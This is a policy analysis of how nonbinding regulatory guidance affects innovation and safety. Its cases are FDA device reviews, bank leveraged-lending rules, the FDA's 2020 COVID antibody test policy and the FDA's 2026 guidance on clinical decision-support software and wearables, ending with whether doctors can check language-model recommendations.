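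The FDA still examined each of these devices and could have rejected any of them. The guidance supplied clarity with no obvious leniency, in the terms of the worked example on the value of waiting. Applications typically go through at least two rounds of questions, and device makers told Stern that requests for additional information were a major source of uncertainty. Guidance could plausibly save months by making some of those rounds unnecessary, although Stern had no data on how much of the delay the rounds caused.

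A faster review could be less careful. Stern, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices*, found that shorter reviews of high-risk heart devices correlate with reports of adverse events. This doesn't show that hurried reviewers missed anything, since devices that pass quickly may differ in other ways, such as how widely doctors use them. The study also didn't single out reviews that guidance had shortened. Still, the correlation is a reason to check the safety record before counting six saved months as a pure gain.

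### Guidance meant to restrain bank lending

US bank regulators have used guidance for the opposite purpose, to make banks more cautious. In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on leveraged lending. Leveraged loans go to companies that already carry a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. The regulators warned that debt of more than six times a borrower's annual earnings would raise concerns in most industries.

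Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* that banks lent more over the following year and a half. The most closely supervised banks cut back only after November 2014, when the regulators published answers to frequently asked questions clarifying what they expected. Their market share fell by 11.0 percentage points by number of loans but only 5.4 points by volume, which suggests that they mostly gave up smaller loans.

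Neither precision nor supervision alone can explain this. The 2013 guidance already contained a number, and although every bank could read the clarifications, only the most intensively supervised banks acted on them. That fits Parrillo's finding that companies under continuous supervision follow guidance to build up trust. But those same banks were already closely supervised in 2013, while lending was growing. Banks may have learned something new about the rules from the clarifications, or they may simply have become convinced that examiners were now serious.

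Lenders that are not banks, such as investment funds, then took over some of the business. Kim and colleagues did not find that these lenders had laxer policies than the banks, but they did find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance the extra lending. Some of the risk that regulators had tried to move out of the banks may therefore have returned as loans to the banks' competitors.

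This migration also makes the comparison harder to interpret. When a bank turns down a loan and a nonbank makes it, the bank's total falls by one and the nonbank's rises by one, so the gap between them grows by two although only one loan has moved. The guidance does not cover nonbanks but still affects their lending, so using them as a comparison group would exaggerate how much lending the guidance prevented. The fall in market share is good evidence that closely supervised banks gave up business, but much weaker evidence that lenders as a whole became more careful.

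The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance and the 2014 clarifications on 5 December 2025. The two agencies considered the guidance overly restrictive and blamed it for pushing leveraged lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter" (OCC, 2025). Their account fits the earlier finding about nonbanks, though they were also defending a decision to relax the rules. GAO had found that the guidance counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so the agencies should have submitted it to Congress, but they never did. According to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), the Federal Reserve had not withdrawn its own version at that point, and it was unclear whether that version had any legal effect.

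The OCC and the FDIC replaced the guidance with eight general principles. Each bank should now write its own definition of a leveraged loan and decide how much risk it is willing to take. Examiners still check underwriting and loan losses, but the instructions are much less precise. The withdrawal took effect immediately, but the agencies committed to putting any further guidance on the subject through notice and comment.

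### Model risk guidance and AI in banks

Bank examiners rely on similar guidance for AI. The federal guidance on model risk, which Richards criticised in his letter, covers banks' AI models as well as older statistical ones. It recommends that people other than the developers test a model and challenge its assumptions. If those people can block the model, the nonbinding guidance has led to a form of safety assurance inside the bank.

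In December 2025, the two agencies rescinded only the leveraged lending documents, not this guidance. Both kinds of guidance depend on the same kind of supervision, so the lending study offers some clues about how banks would respond to model risk guidance on AI. The largest banks would probably take it most seriously, especially once examiners explained how it applies to a particular kind of system. But a lender outside bank supervision could use the same AI model to make the same loans without any independent testing. Strict guidance for banks might therefore slow AI deployment at banks more than in lending as a whole.

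This comparison is limited because how far an activity migrates depends on whether customers have a substitute outside the rules. Leveraged lending could move easily from banks to funds because borrowers care little which one makes the loan. A hospital can't replace a regulated diagnostic program as easily unless someone offers a similar product that the rules don't cover. AI products differ widely in whether such substitutes exist.

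### Lighter binding rules for medical devices

Rogers's study covers devices for which the FDA lowered the legal requirements, so its findings are about looser binding rules, not guidance.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need premarket approval backed by clinical evidence, which costs a company $75 million on average. The maker of a Class II device typically has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. These estimates come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its facility. As evidence about a type of device accumulates, the FDA can move the whole type to a lower class.

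Rogers compiled these moves from 1980 to 2015 and compared the affected types with types that had similar characteristics beforehand, types that the FDA moved later, and types that resembled the affected ones. The affected and comparison types had followed similar paths before the moves. To reduce the problem with petitions, the analysis of moves from Class III to Class II includes only those that the FDA made on its own initiative. Companies also found the timing hard to predict. For example, the FDA took nearly a decade to reclassify soft contact lenses.

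| Outcome | Class III to Class II, such as soft contact lenses | Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140–315% | Patent filings rose modestly |
| Entry by firms new to medical devices | Rose by 600% | Rose by 72% |
| Entry by firms that already made other devices | Rose fivefold | No effect |
| Serious adverse events | No significant change | Fell significantly |

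Innovation increased most among smaller firms with less regulatory experience. Prices of outpatient procedures that used the Class I devices fell by 32%, which Rogers attributes to greater competition.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023), reported that entry by new firms rose by 200% after moves to Class I, compared with 72% in the later version. It also reported a tenfold rise after moves to Class II, again well above the later figure. Both versions show increases, so the finding that lighter requirements attract new companies looks solid.

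The safety result is harder to explain, because serious adverse events fell after companies no longer needed clearance for each new Class I device. Rogers argues that legal liability replaced review. In the 1990s, companies could often defend themselves against injury claims by pointing to FDA clearance of their Class II devices. Once a device moved to Class I, they lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which can't easily escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. A later round of deregulation, after companies had already lost the defence, brought no detectable change in safety. Inventors also did more safety-related research after the earlier moves to Class I, judging by the text of their patents.

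This evidence is persuasive but indirect. Adverse event counts depend on people reporting the events, and a company with more to fear from lawsuits might also report more guardedly. In the subset of device types with insurance claims data, the result persists when Rogers adjusts for how often doctors used the devices, so a drop in use is unlikely to explain it.

The FDA had also picked devices with good safety records. After Congress called for a review in the 1990s, it scored Class II types by their average yearly adverse events and moved those below a cutoff to lighter requirements. Rogers finds that the technology's maturity also matters. When engineers already understood how a mature device could fail, lighter requirements lowered the cost of entry without making devices less safe. Relaxing the rules earlier, while people were still discovering how a device could fail, could encourage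 innovation but increase risk.

In the 2023 version, Rogers calculated that moving every Class II device to Class I could be worth as much as $132 billion a year. In support, Rogers argued that among the devices the FDA had deregulated, adverse events fell most for those it considered riskiest. But the FDA had deregulated only devices it judged suitable, so the estimate is weak evidence of what would happen if an agency exempted products without that selection.

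The liability explanation applies to AI only where courts can do a similar job. An injured person must be able to trace the harm to a product and find a company able to pay. When an AI system gives a doctor bad advice, the maker may blame the doctor for following it, and the patient may never learn that software was involved. Exempting the system from review would then remove a safeguard without strengthening liability. New AI products also lack the long injury records that allowed the FDA to choose candidates for exemption.

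### Which kinds of AI guidance could have similar effects

The device guidance Stern studied was unusually specific. The FDA listed what it would look for in applications for named types of product, which it could do because it already had experience with them. Companies first submitted drug-eluting stents for approval in 2002, but the FDA didn't publish its guidance until 2008, after it had received five applications and approved four, so the guidance benefited later applicants.

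An agency that wants to help the first makers of a new AI product has no such experience. It can publish early and stay general, as DSIT did with its five principles, but a developer can't turn a principle such as fairness directly into tests. Or it can write precise criteria based on guesses, the danger Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see in settling details too soon. Stern suggests a middle course, in which companies work with the FDA on evaluation standards before they apply. That could help AI companies too, but the first company to do it might shape the standards to suit its own product.

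A general document can also leave companies hesitant. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* examines nanomedicine, the medical use of extremely small particles, around the time of a 2007 FDA report on the agency's planned approach to the field. The study found that regulatory uncertainty slowed the step from research to technical applications, particularly for emerging topics. It is more about uncertainty than the merits of the report, but it shows that publishing an agency's approach doesn't necessarily resolve the questions that make companies hesitate.

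Researchers could use generic drugs to test the effect of precise guidance with far more than four events. The FDA publishes product-specific guidance that describes the studies it recommends for showing that a copy is equivalent to a particular brand-name drug. It has done this for many drugs at different times, so researchers could compare drugs that already had guidance with similar ones still waiting for it. They would need to look at when companies started development and when the copies went on sale, to avoid the problem with Stern's clock. They would also have to allow for the possibility that the FDA writes guidance first for the drugs that companies most want to copy.

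Even a good study of generic drugs would only show how guidance works when companies still have to pass a review. The devices Stern studied also went through review, and those Rogers followed into Class I were established, low-risk products. These cases don't show what happens when guidance lets companies sell an unfamiliar product with no review, as the FDA's 2020 guidance on antibody tests did.

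## The FDA's 2020 antibody test policy

On 16 March 2020, the FDA announced that companies could sell COVID-19 antibody tests without submitting them for review. These tests detect antibodies that the immune system makes in response to the virus, so they can reveal a past infection but can't reliably diagnose a current one. By the end of April, 164 commercial manufacturers had notified the FDA of their tests, while the agency had authorised about ten.

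### What the guidance allowed

A company normally needs FDA clearance or approval before it sells a medical test. In a declared emergency, the agency can instead grant an emergency use authorisation if it reasonably believes that the test may be effective and that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Policy for Diagnostic Tests for Coronavirus Disease-2019 during the Public Health Emergency* (2020) waived even this lighter review for antibody tests. The agency would not object to a sale if the company had checked the test's accuracy in its own studies, notified the FDA and arranged for test reports to carry warnings, including that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that nobody should diagnose or rule out an infection from the result alone.

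The policy was an exercise of enforcement discretion, and every page of the document carried the heading "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". Because of the emergency, the FDA put the policy into effect immediately, without public comment.

The FDA reasoned that antibody tests were simpler than the molecular tests that detect the virus itself, and that they served only to identify antibodies. It was also short of reviewers. According to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need for COVID-19 Testing* (2022), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the FDA's parent department, the agency's microbiology staff normally process about 100 test applications a year but received more than 100 emergency requests a month that spring. Although the FDA had not concluded that the antibody tests on offer were accurate, it decided to spend its reviewers'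 time on diagnostic tests because it expected antibody tests mainly to help researchers study the spread of the virus.

The guidance recommended three kinds of validation study for antibody tests, but it set no minimum accuracy and didn't ask companies to submit their results, which left the checking to companies and their customers. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* (2020), Shah and Shuren, two senior FDA officials, wrote that the agency had meant to limit the tests to laboratories with special expertise. They knew of several laboratories that had tested commercial kits themselves and used only the suitable ones. Kits that laboratories checked this way had some safety assurance.

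But the guidance on antibody tests referred only to laboratories and to healthcare workers at the point of care. The stricter limit came from a separate law on laboratory standards, and the FDA did not state it explicitly in its antibody policy until May, according to GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022). A clinic that bought kits in April could easily have missed the limit.

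### Seven weeks of open entry

The counts below come from GAO, the inspector general, Shah and Shuren, and a later article by two FDA officials that Fierce Biotech quoted.

| Date | Antibody tests |
|---|---|
| 30 March 2020 | 37 commercial manufacturers had notified the FDA |
| End of April 2020 | 164 had notified it; the FDA had authorised 10 tests |
| 4 May 2020 | The FDA had authorised 12 tests and tightened the policy |
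| November 2020 | The FDA had removed 167 tests from its public list |
| 1 February 2021 | It had removed 225 |
| 30 July 2021 | It had removed 268 commercial tests |

The gap between 164 and 10 overstates how much the policy added to the market. The FDA had put antibody tests at the back of its review queue, and it would probably have authorised more of them by then if it had reviewed them all from the start. By 4 May, almost half of the commercial tests on offer were already the subject of an application or preliminary talks with the agency. GAO also found that the FDA didn't track which of the tests on its lists companies made or sold. Still, companies needed either an authorisation or this policy to sell an antibody test lawfully, and dozens were ready to use the policy within two weeks. This is strong evidence that the guidance sped up deployment.

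Some sellers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved or authorised their tests. Others promoted tests for diagnosis or for use at home, which the guidance did not allow. The required warning may have done little to protect buyers, because it appeared in the report of a patient's result, after the buyer had bought the kit. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* describes how any manufacturer that notified the FDA could get its product listed on the agency's website. A buyer could easily mistake the listing for approval. By September 2021, the FDA's contacts with developers of all types of COVID-19 test had led companies to drop a false claim of approval or withdraw a test in 202 cases.

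In April 2020 the government began evaluating antibody tests itself, at the National Cancer Institute (NCI). According to Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), the institute ran each test on 30 blood samples that contained antibodies and 80 that did not. It had sent the FDA results for 13 tests by 4 May, and Shah and Shuren reported that a "concerning number" of commercial tests performed poorly or came with improper claims. By early 2021, the FDA had found inadequate performance data in two-thirds of the applications for tests that the NCI evaluated. The share of all antibody tests that were bad may have been different, because the NCI did not choose tests at random and a decent test can come with a poor application.

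### Why accuracy mattered

When few people have had a disease, even a small error rate can make a positive antibody test result unreliable. Suppose 2,000 people take a test in a town where 5% have been infected. The test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 90% of the people who have had the virus, and 95% specificity, meaning that it gives a negative result to 95% of those who haven't. It gives a positive result to 90 of the 100 people who were infected and to 95 of the 1,900 who were not. Only 90 of the 185 positive results, or about 49%, are correct.

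The same test's positive results would be correct 82% of the time in a town where 20% of people had been infected, but only 15% of the time where 1% had. Shah and Shuren warned of this problem and suggested that some people might need two tests. In the example, a second test of the same quality would again be positive for 81 of the 90 infected people who tested positive the first time, and for about 5 of the 95 uninfected people who did. About 94% of the people with two positive results would then have had the virus, provided the two tests don't tend to be wrong about the same people.

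Unreliable accuracy figures also undermine research, which was the FDA's main reason for opening the market. In the example, 9.25% of the town tests positive although only 5% have had the virus. Researchers who know the test's true accuracy can correct for its errors and recover the 5%. If they believe a manufacturer's claim of 98% specificity, they will estimate an infection rate of about 8%.

Even the government's testing left a lot of doubt about how accurate individual kits were. If a kit wrongly flagged 4 of the NCI's 80 negative samples, its measured specificity would be 95%, but with so few samples the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to almost 99%. In the example town, fewer than 30% of positive results would be correct at the low end of that range, and more than 75% at the high end.

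### The May reversal

From 4 May, the FDA expected commercial manufacturers to apply for emergency authorisation within ten business days of notifying the agency. The deadline for tests already on sale was 18 May, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2020) told clients. The FDA also published minimum accuracy figures for the first time. Companies could keep selling their tests while they waited for a decision. Tests that a specialist laboratory had developed for its own use stayed exempt because they would reach fewer people.

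The FDA could reverse the policy with a single document, but removing tests from the market took much longer. One commercial antibody test stayed on the FDA's list for 359 days before the agency refused to authorise it. By February 2021, the FDA had sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert, which allows officials to hold their shipments at the border. The FDA removed tests either because the company hadn't fixed a serious problem in time or because the company never applied for authorisation, so the 268 removals are not a count of inaccurate tests.

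The clean-up also took up reviewers' time, which the policy was meant to save. From May 2020, the FDA gave priority to applications for tests already on the market without review, alongside those that would do most to expand testing. Some developers of other tests waited five months or more before learning that the agency would not review them.

The FDA learned little about the unreviewed tests while people were using them. By September 2021, it had identified only five reports of problems with unauthorised COVID-19 tests of any kind, although it received more than 18,000 reports about COVID-19 tests by the end of that year. Officials thought few people were using the unauthorised tests, but GAO pointed out that until November 2021 the FDA had not explicitly told their developers that they had to report problems. The inspector general concluded that the effect on public health was unknown.

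### Diagnostic tests under the same document

The March guidance also let manufacturers sell diagnostic tests, which detect a current infection, before authorisation. But the FDA expected them to apply for authorisation within 15 business days and to post performance data on their websites. Few manufacturers sold these tests without waiting for authorisation.

Insurance coverage also differed between the two markets, so the application deadline may not be the whole explanation. One diagnostic developer that did sell early told the inspector general that insurers wouldn't pay for its test because it had no authorisation. Authorisation also gave companies some protection from lawsuits. For antibody tests, by contrast, the Trump administration required insurers to cover the full cost, according to *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021). Companies may therefore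 choose review even when guidance lets them skip it, if authorisation helps them get paid by insurers or protects them from lawsuits.

A deadline didn't deter laboratories. From 29 February, specialist laboratories could use their own diagnostic tests if they applied to the FDA within 15 business days, and 245 had notified the agency by 11 May. Of the first seven, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with design or validation. The FDA later found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications from laboratories. Most of these laboratories made mistakes even though they were expert users and knew that the FDA would soon look at their evidence. The deadline gave the agency a chance to help them fix the problems, but often only after patients had received results.

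### The officials' verdict

In February 2021, Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its diagnostics office, assessed the March 2020 policy in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They called it "flawed" and wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without review, even within the limits they had set. CNN's *February 13 coronavirus news* (2021) reported the article as an admission that the agency had moved too fast.

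According to MedTech Dive's summary, they explained that the FDA had expected expert laboratories to choose good tests, but demand spread far beyond research. Government officials promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy, and insurance covered uses that the science didn't support. Some sellers marketed tests made by other companies, mostly outside the United States. False claims and falsified data were much more common with antibody tests than with diagnostic tests.

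The verdict is more credible because Shuren was criticising a decision he had defended in May 2020 as appropriate for its time, although regulators have an interest in concluding that products need a regulator's review. The two officials accepted that other factors may have driven the flood of tests, but held the policy responsible for allowing it.

Shuren and Stenzel concluded that the FDA should authorise tests before anyone sells them, and that the government should be ready, before the next outbreak, to test products itself. GAO wanted the FDA to decide in advance when it would start and stop using enforcement discretion for unauthorised tests. Shuren and Stenzel had planned to revisit the March policy once they had authorised several antibody tests, but the guidance gave no end date or condition for ending it.

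### The cost of reviewing too slowly

The case for the policy begins with a shortage of working tests in February 2020. For most of that month, the only authorised diagnostic test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and many public health laboratories couldn't get it to work. Industry groups told GAO that enforcement discretion then helped to expand testing quickly, and two of them thought the authorisation process may have held back the early response. These groups represent test developers, so they aren't neutral, but the shortage was real. Shah and Shuren also argued that early access to antibody tests had produced important information, though they didn't name any findings.

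The strongest evidence that review can be too slow comes from a different product, the rapid home test for current infection. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* reports that the FDA published its requirements in July 2020 and had authorised only six home tests by April 2021. Germany, which introduced its formal approval system in March 2021, had 27 by then. The FDA wanted at least 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, plus a separate study of whether ordinary people could use the test. The strict accuracy standards did make positive results more reliable. In the example town, about 83% of positive results would be correct with a test that just met them, instead of 49%.

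Germany began with loose rules. Rinehart quotes a consultant who recalled European distributors "hunting in China for products" and passing the manufacturers' forms on to the state. When doubts about accuracy grew, the government raised its standards and paid only for tests that met them. Its advantage in 2021 came largely from approving good tests quickly.

Rinehart also cites an estimate that rapid tests would have prevented 117,000 deaths and added $395 billion to US economic output if they had been available from June to December 2020. He attributes these losses to the FDA's delays. The figures come from *Economic Benefits of COVID-19 Screening Tests* (Atkeson, Droste and colleagues, 2020), which simulated the epidemic across five age groups and 66 economic sectors, assuming that only some people would obey instructions to isolate. It compared the existing level of testing with federal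 programmes that would regularly screen large numbers of people, most of them without symptoms.

So the estimate measures the value of a national screening programme, not of faster authorisation alone. Such a programme would also have needed federal money, a huge supply of tests and a public willing to take them. The results depend heavily on how the programme handles false positives. The Minneapolis Fed's *Saving lives and spurring growth* reports that one version adds $244 billion to output if laboratories recheck half of the positive results, and $541 billion if they recheck all of them. Delay may well have led to many deaths, but nobody has isolated the FDA's share of them. Because the benefits depend on accuracy, the estimate is much better evidence for faster review than for no review.

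### How far AI products resemble antibody tests

AI companies could probably enter a newly opened market at least as fast as the antibody test makers did, since software needs no factory or shipping. Many also build their products on another company's model, and may know as little about how that model was tested as the firms that resold foreign kits knew about the testing of those kits. False claims of approval would be just as easy to make. Reversing the policy could be harder. The FDA had a list of the companies that had notified it and could stop imported kits at the border, but an agency that exempts AI software without asking for notification may not know whom to contact when it reverses the exemption.

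However, the number of antibody tests is a poor guide to how many AI products would appear under a similar policy. In spring 2020, the pandemic created extraordinary demand for the tests, which politicians promoted and insurers paid for. An agency that exempts a type of medical software in an ordinary year should expect a much smaller rush of products.

Bad antibody tests were also unusually easy to expose, because the NCI needed only 110 blood samples whose correct results it already knew. AI systems can be harder to check, because experts may disagree about the right answer to a doctor's question, and a system's accuracy can change between hospitals or after an update. The FDA took seven weeks to recognise the problem with antibody tests and change its policy, and it could take far longer with AI software.

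## AI software in medicine since the FDA's 2026 guidance

In January 2026, the FDA again widened the range of medical products that companies can sell without its review, this time outside an emergency. The products were software that advises clinicians and wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure. The agency published a guidance document for each category on 6 January and reissued the software guidance on 29 January.

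Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called unusual for changes of this size. Anyone can send comments now, but the FDA may not act on them until it next revises the documents. Parrillo favours inviting comments before an agency adopts guidance of this kind.

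### Software that Congress exempted

Congress created part of the exemption for medical software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the Act, software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria, so its makers don't need FDA clearance. The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
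|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Reads a radiologist's written report | Analyses the scan itself |
| It works from medical information about the patient or from other medical sources, such as clinical guidelines | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Ranks treatment options for a doctor | Advises the patient directly |
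| It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | Explains the inputs, method and evidence behind a suggestion | Raises an alarm for a stroke, when there is no time to check |

The first criterion keeps most of today's authorised medical AI under review, because most of it reads scans. The fourth is the strongest justification for the exemption, because it relies on the doctor to check the software. A doctor who can see why a program suggests a drug can refuse the suggestion. This provides only a little safety assurance, because a doctor judges one recommendation at a time and can't see how often the program is wrong.

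Congress also allowed the health secretary to return a type of software to device regulation after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must do so through a formal order, with notice and a comment period.

### What the FDA changed

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third criterion strictly. It classed a program as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a disease. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, report the complaint that developers had to build artificial choices into their tools even where clinical guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate's health committee, also criticised the 2022 guidance.

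The FDA still considers a program that gives a single answer to be a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. At a briefing in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that this covers a single risk score where giving one is clinically appropriate. The agency has not defined "clinically appropriate", so developers have to judge that themselves.

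Some readers have confused software that Congress exempted with software that the FDA has chosen not to regulate. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary, describes one of the FDA's examples of enforcement discretion as software that can qualify as "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger point out that a company can sell its product either way, but the FDA can withdraw its discretion at any time. Danzis and Dworkin advise companies to consider whether the policy will outlast the current administration before basing long-term investments on it. By August, Makary had left the FDA and Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner.

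The FDA also seems to expect less disclosure under the fourth criterion. It still recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, including the data they used and the results of any clinical studies. But it now accepts a summary of the general approach, with detail suited to the user and the information most important to the decision placed first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, which had found the 2022 recommendations almost impossible to meet. A busy doctor may well read a short summary more carefully than a long one, but a hospital committee deciding whether to buy the software needs the long one, and it is largely up to the developer whether to provide it.

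Lawyers disagree about how significant the changes are. Covington, where Danzis and Dworkin work, sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) finds "major interpretive changes" to the third criterion. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* sees a significant shift in the FDA's approach and notes that the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January.

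The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. The guidance didn't change the statute or loosen requirements for software that reads images, supports urgent decisions or advises patients. But a company whose program gives doctors one diagnosis or one risk score may no longer need clearance. In the terms of the worked example on the value of waiting, this change is mainly leniency. It adds less clarity because the FDA didn't define the key phrase.

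### Heart risk next year and heart risk tomorrow

One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. It uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. A company can sell this program without review. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it needs review, because the doctor would not have time to consider the basis for the prediction.

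The FDA applies the same reasoning to other conditions. A program can recommend surgery or conservative treatment for chronic low back pain without review, but not for acute pain after an injury. It can also estimate a patient's chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant without review, but it needs review if it uses near real-time measurements to estimate the chance of death during the operation.

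The FDA has not said where between a day and a year the line falls, so a company with a 30-day prediction has to guess. In March an official said that some predictions about the next 24 hours might meet the fourth criterion after all. According to the FDA, though, a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements supports a time-critical decision. Ranji, a physician who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements* that some of the FDA's examples of exempt software also deal with problems that can be urgent in hospital. One example is a program that recommends antibiotics.

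It is reasonable to regulate how much time doctors have to think, because people tend to rely too much on automated advice (automation bias), and the FDA notes that this gets worse when they have to act quickly. But having time doesn't help a doctor find every kind of error. Suppose a program tells a doctor that each of 200 patients has a 5% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, when the true figure is 10%. The doctor would expect about one heart attack a year in this group and would see about two. Few doctors would notice the difference, and even one who checked every input could miss the error, which only a study of many patients would reveal. In the meantime, some patients might go without treatment that their doctor would have offered if the estimate had been correct.

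### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

The second January document covers general wellness products, which are meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claims about disease. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, over a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure. The agency argued that WHOOP could not sell the feature as a wellness product because measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

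In the new guidance, the FDA dropped that position. A wearable can now estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation as a wellness product if it doesn't pierce the skin and the company makes no medical claims for it. The company must not present it as a substitute for an authorised device or use it to prompt specific medical treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought the FDA had been "on thin ice" with its letter, expect many more products to reach the market without review.

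They also see a gain in fairness. Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold watches with unregulated heart rate monitors. Smaller and more cautious companies that asked the FDA about similar products learned that theirs counted as medical devices. In this case, the lack of clarity mainly held back the companies that asked.

The safety conditions are harder to follow. A wearable may show values that look like clinical ones only if someone has validated them, but the manufacturer's own testing is enough, and that testing alone doesn't assure safety. The wearable can suggest that the user see a doctor when a reading falls outside a range "appropriate for general wellness use", but it can't call the reading abnormal or mention a clinical threshold. A person with dangerously high blood pressure might therefore get a vague suggestion and ignore it. Danzis and Dworkin also ask how a company can tell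 customers that it has validated its readings when it may not claim clinical accuracy.

### What companies did afterwards

At almost the same time as the guidance, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions on its own, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to medical records and wearable data that users upload. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) describe the three events together as a dramatic shift in health care AI.

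The guidance is unlikely to have caused either launch, and neither Goodman and Morgan nor Ranji attributes them to it. Utah's announcement came on the same day as the FDA's, so the work behind it must have started earlier. Doctronic's system and ChatGPT Health both deal with patients, whereas the FDA's software guidance exempts only tools for professionals. Makary had also said that the FDA should "get out of the way", so the launches and the guidance may reflect the same political climate.

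Companies were also selling AI features without FDA review before 2026. In 2024, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users wellness advice. The company said this needed no submission to the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

The same article, published in September 2026, describes how the rules influence what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, said that most generative AI tools in medicine were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many companies were building administrative tools, or software that follows established guidelines, while they waited for the FDA to explain what evidence it would want for anything more ambitious. Others were going ahead regardless, depending on their size and appetite for risk. This is one lawyer's impression, but it fits the theory that uncertainty makes companies wait. Companies can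 also avoid the uncertainty by choosing products that need no review, which the theory leaves out.

Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* reports that adoption of AI in clinics has been uneven because of unanswered questions about liability, cost, clinical impact and oversight. The January guidance addresses only oversight. It may make hospitals more worried about liability, because a hospital that buys a tool the FDA hasn't reviewed can't cite FDA clearance if a patient sues.

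The number of authorised devices is a poor measure of the guidance's effect. The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by early December 2025 and more than 1,500 by September 2026, so companies kept applying. But 78% of the 1,357 were for radiology, and the guidance did not affect software that analyses images. The tools it did affect would not appear in the count, because their makers do not have to submit them to the FDA. The FDA has no list of these tools, whereas in 2020 it had a list of the companies selling unreviewed antibody tests.

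The FDA is also testing a more controlled exemption through a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can offer digital health products without premarket authorisation while they collect data on how well the products work in practice. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. The pilot allows the FDA to know which products are in use and learn from them.

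### Whether a doctor can check a language model

The effect of the January guidance depends heavily on whether software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can meet the fourth criterion. Goodman and Morgan, of the University of Maryland School of Medicine, expect that many generative AI tools offering diagnostic suggestions could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. Makary presented the guidance as a policy on AI, but it hardly mentions AI except to list it among the methods a developer might describe to users. In March an FDA official said a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

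Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that language models can't show the real basis for their answers. That basis is a long calculation that nobody can read, and the explanation a model gives is just more output from the same model. The explanation may cite a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, and it may sound confident when the underlying probabilities are close.

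Xu illustrates this with an invented case. An 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function needs apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The prescribing information recommends the lower dose of 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three conditions on age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. The model recommends 5 mg and cites a nonexistent guideline in support. The hurried doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

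The argument goes too far in one respect, because the doctor can catch this error without understanding the model's calculation. The correct dose is in the prescribing information and takes a minute to look up. The legal criterion is whether the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation, and a model that links to the right page makes that easy. But the case does show that the criterion achieves little if doctors can check but usually don't, and a fluent explanation with a citation gives them less reason to check.

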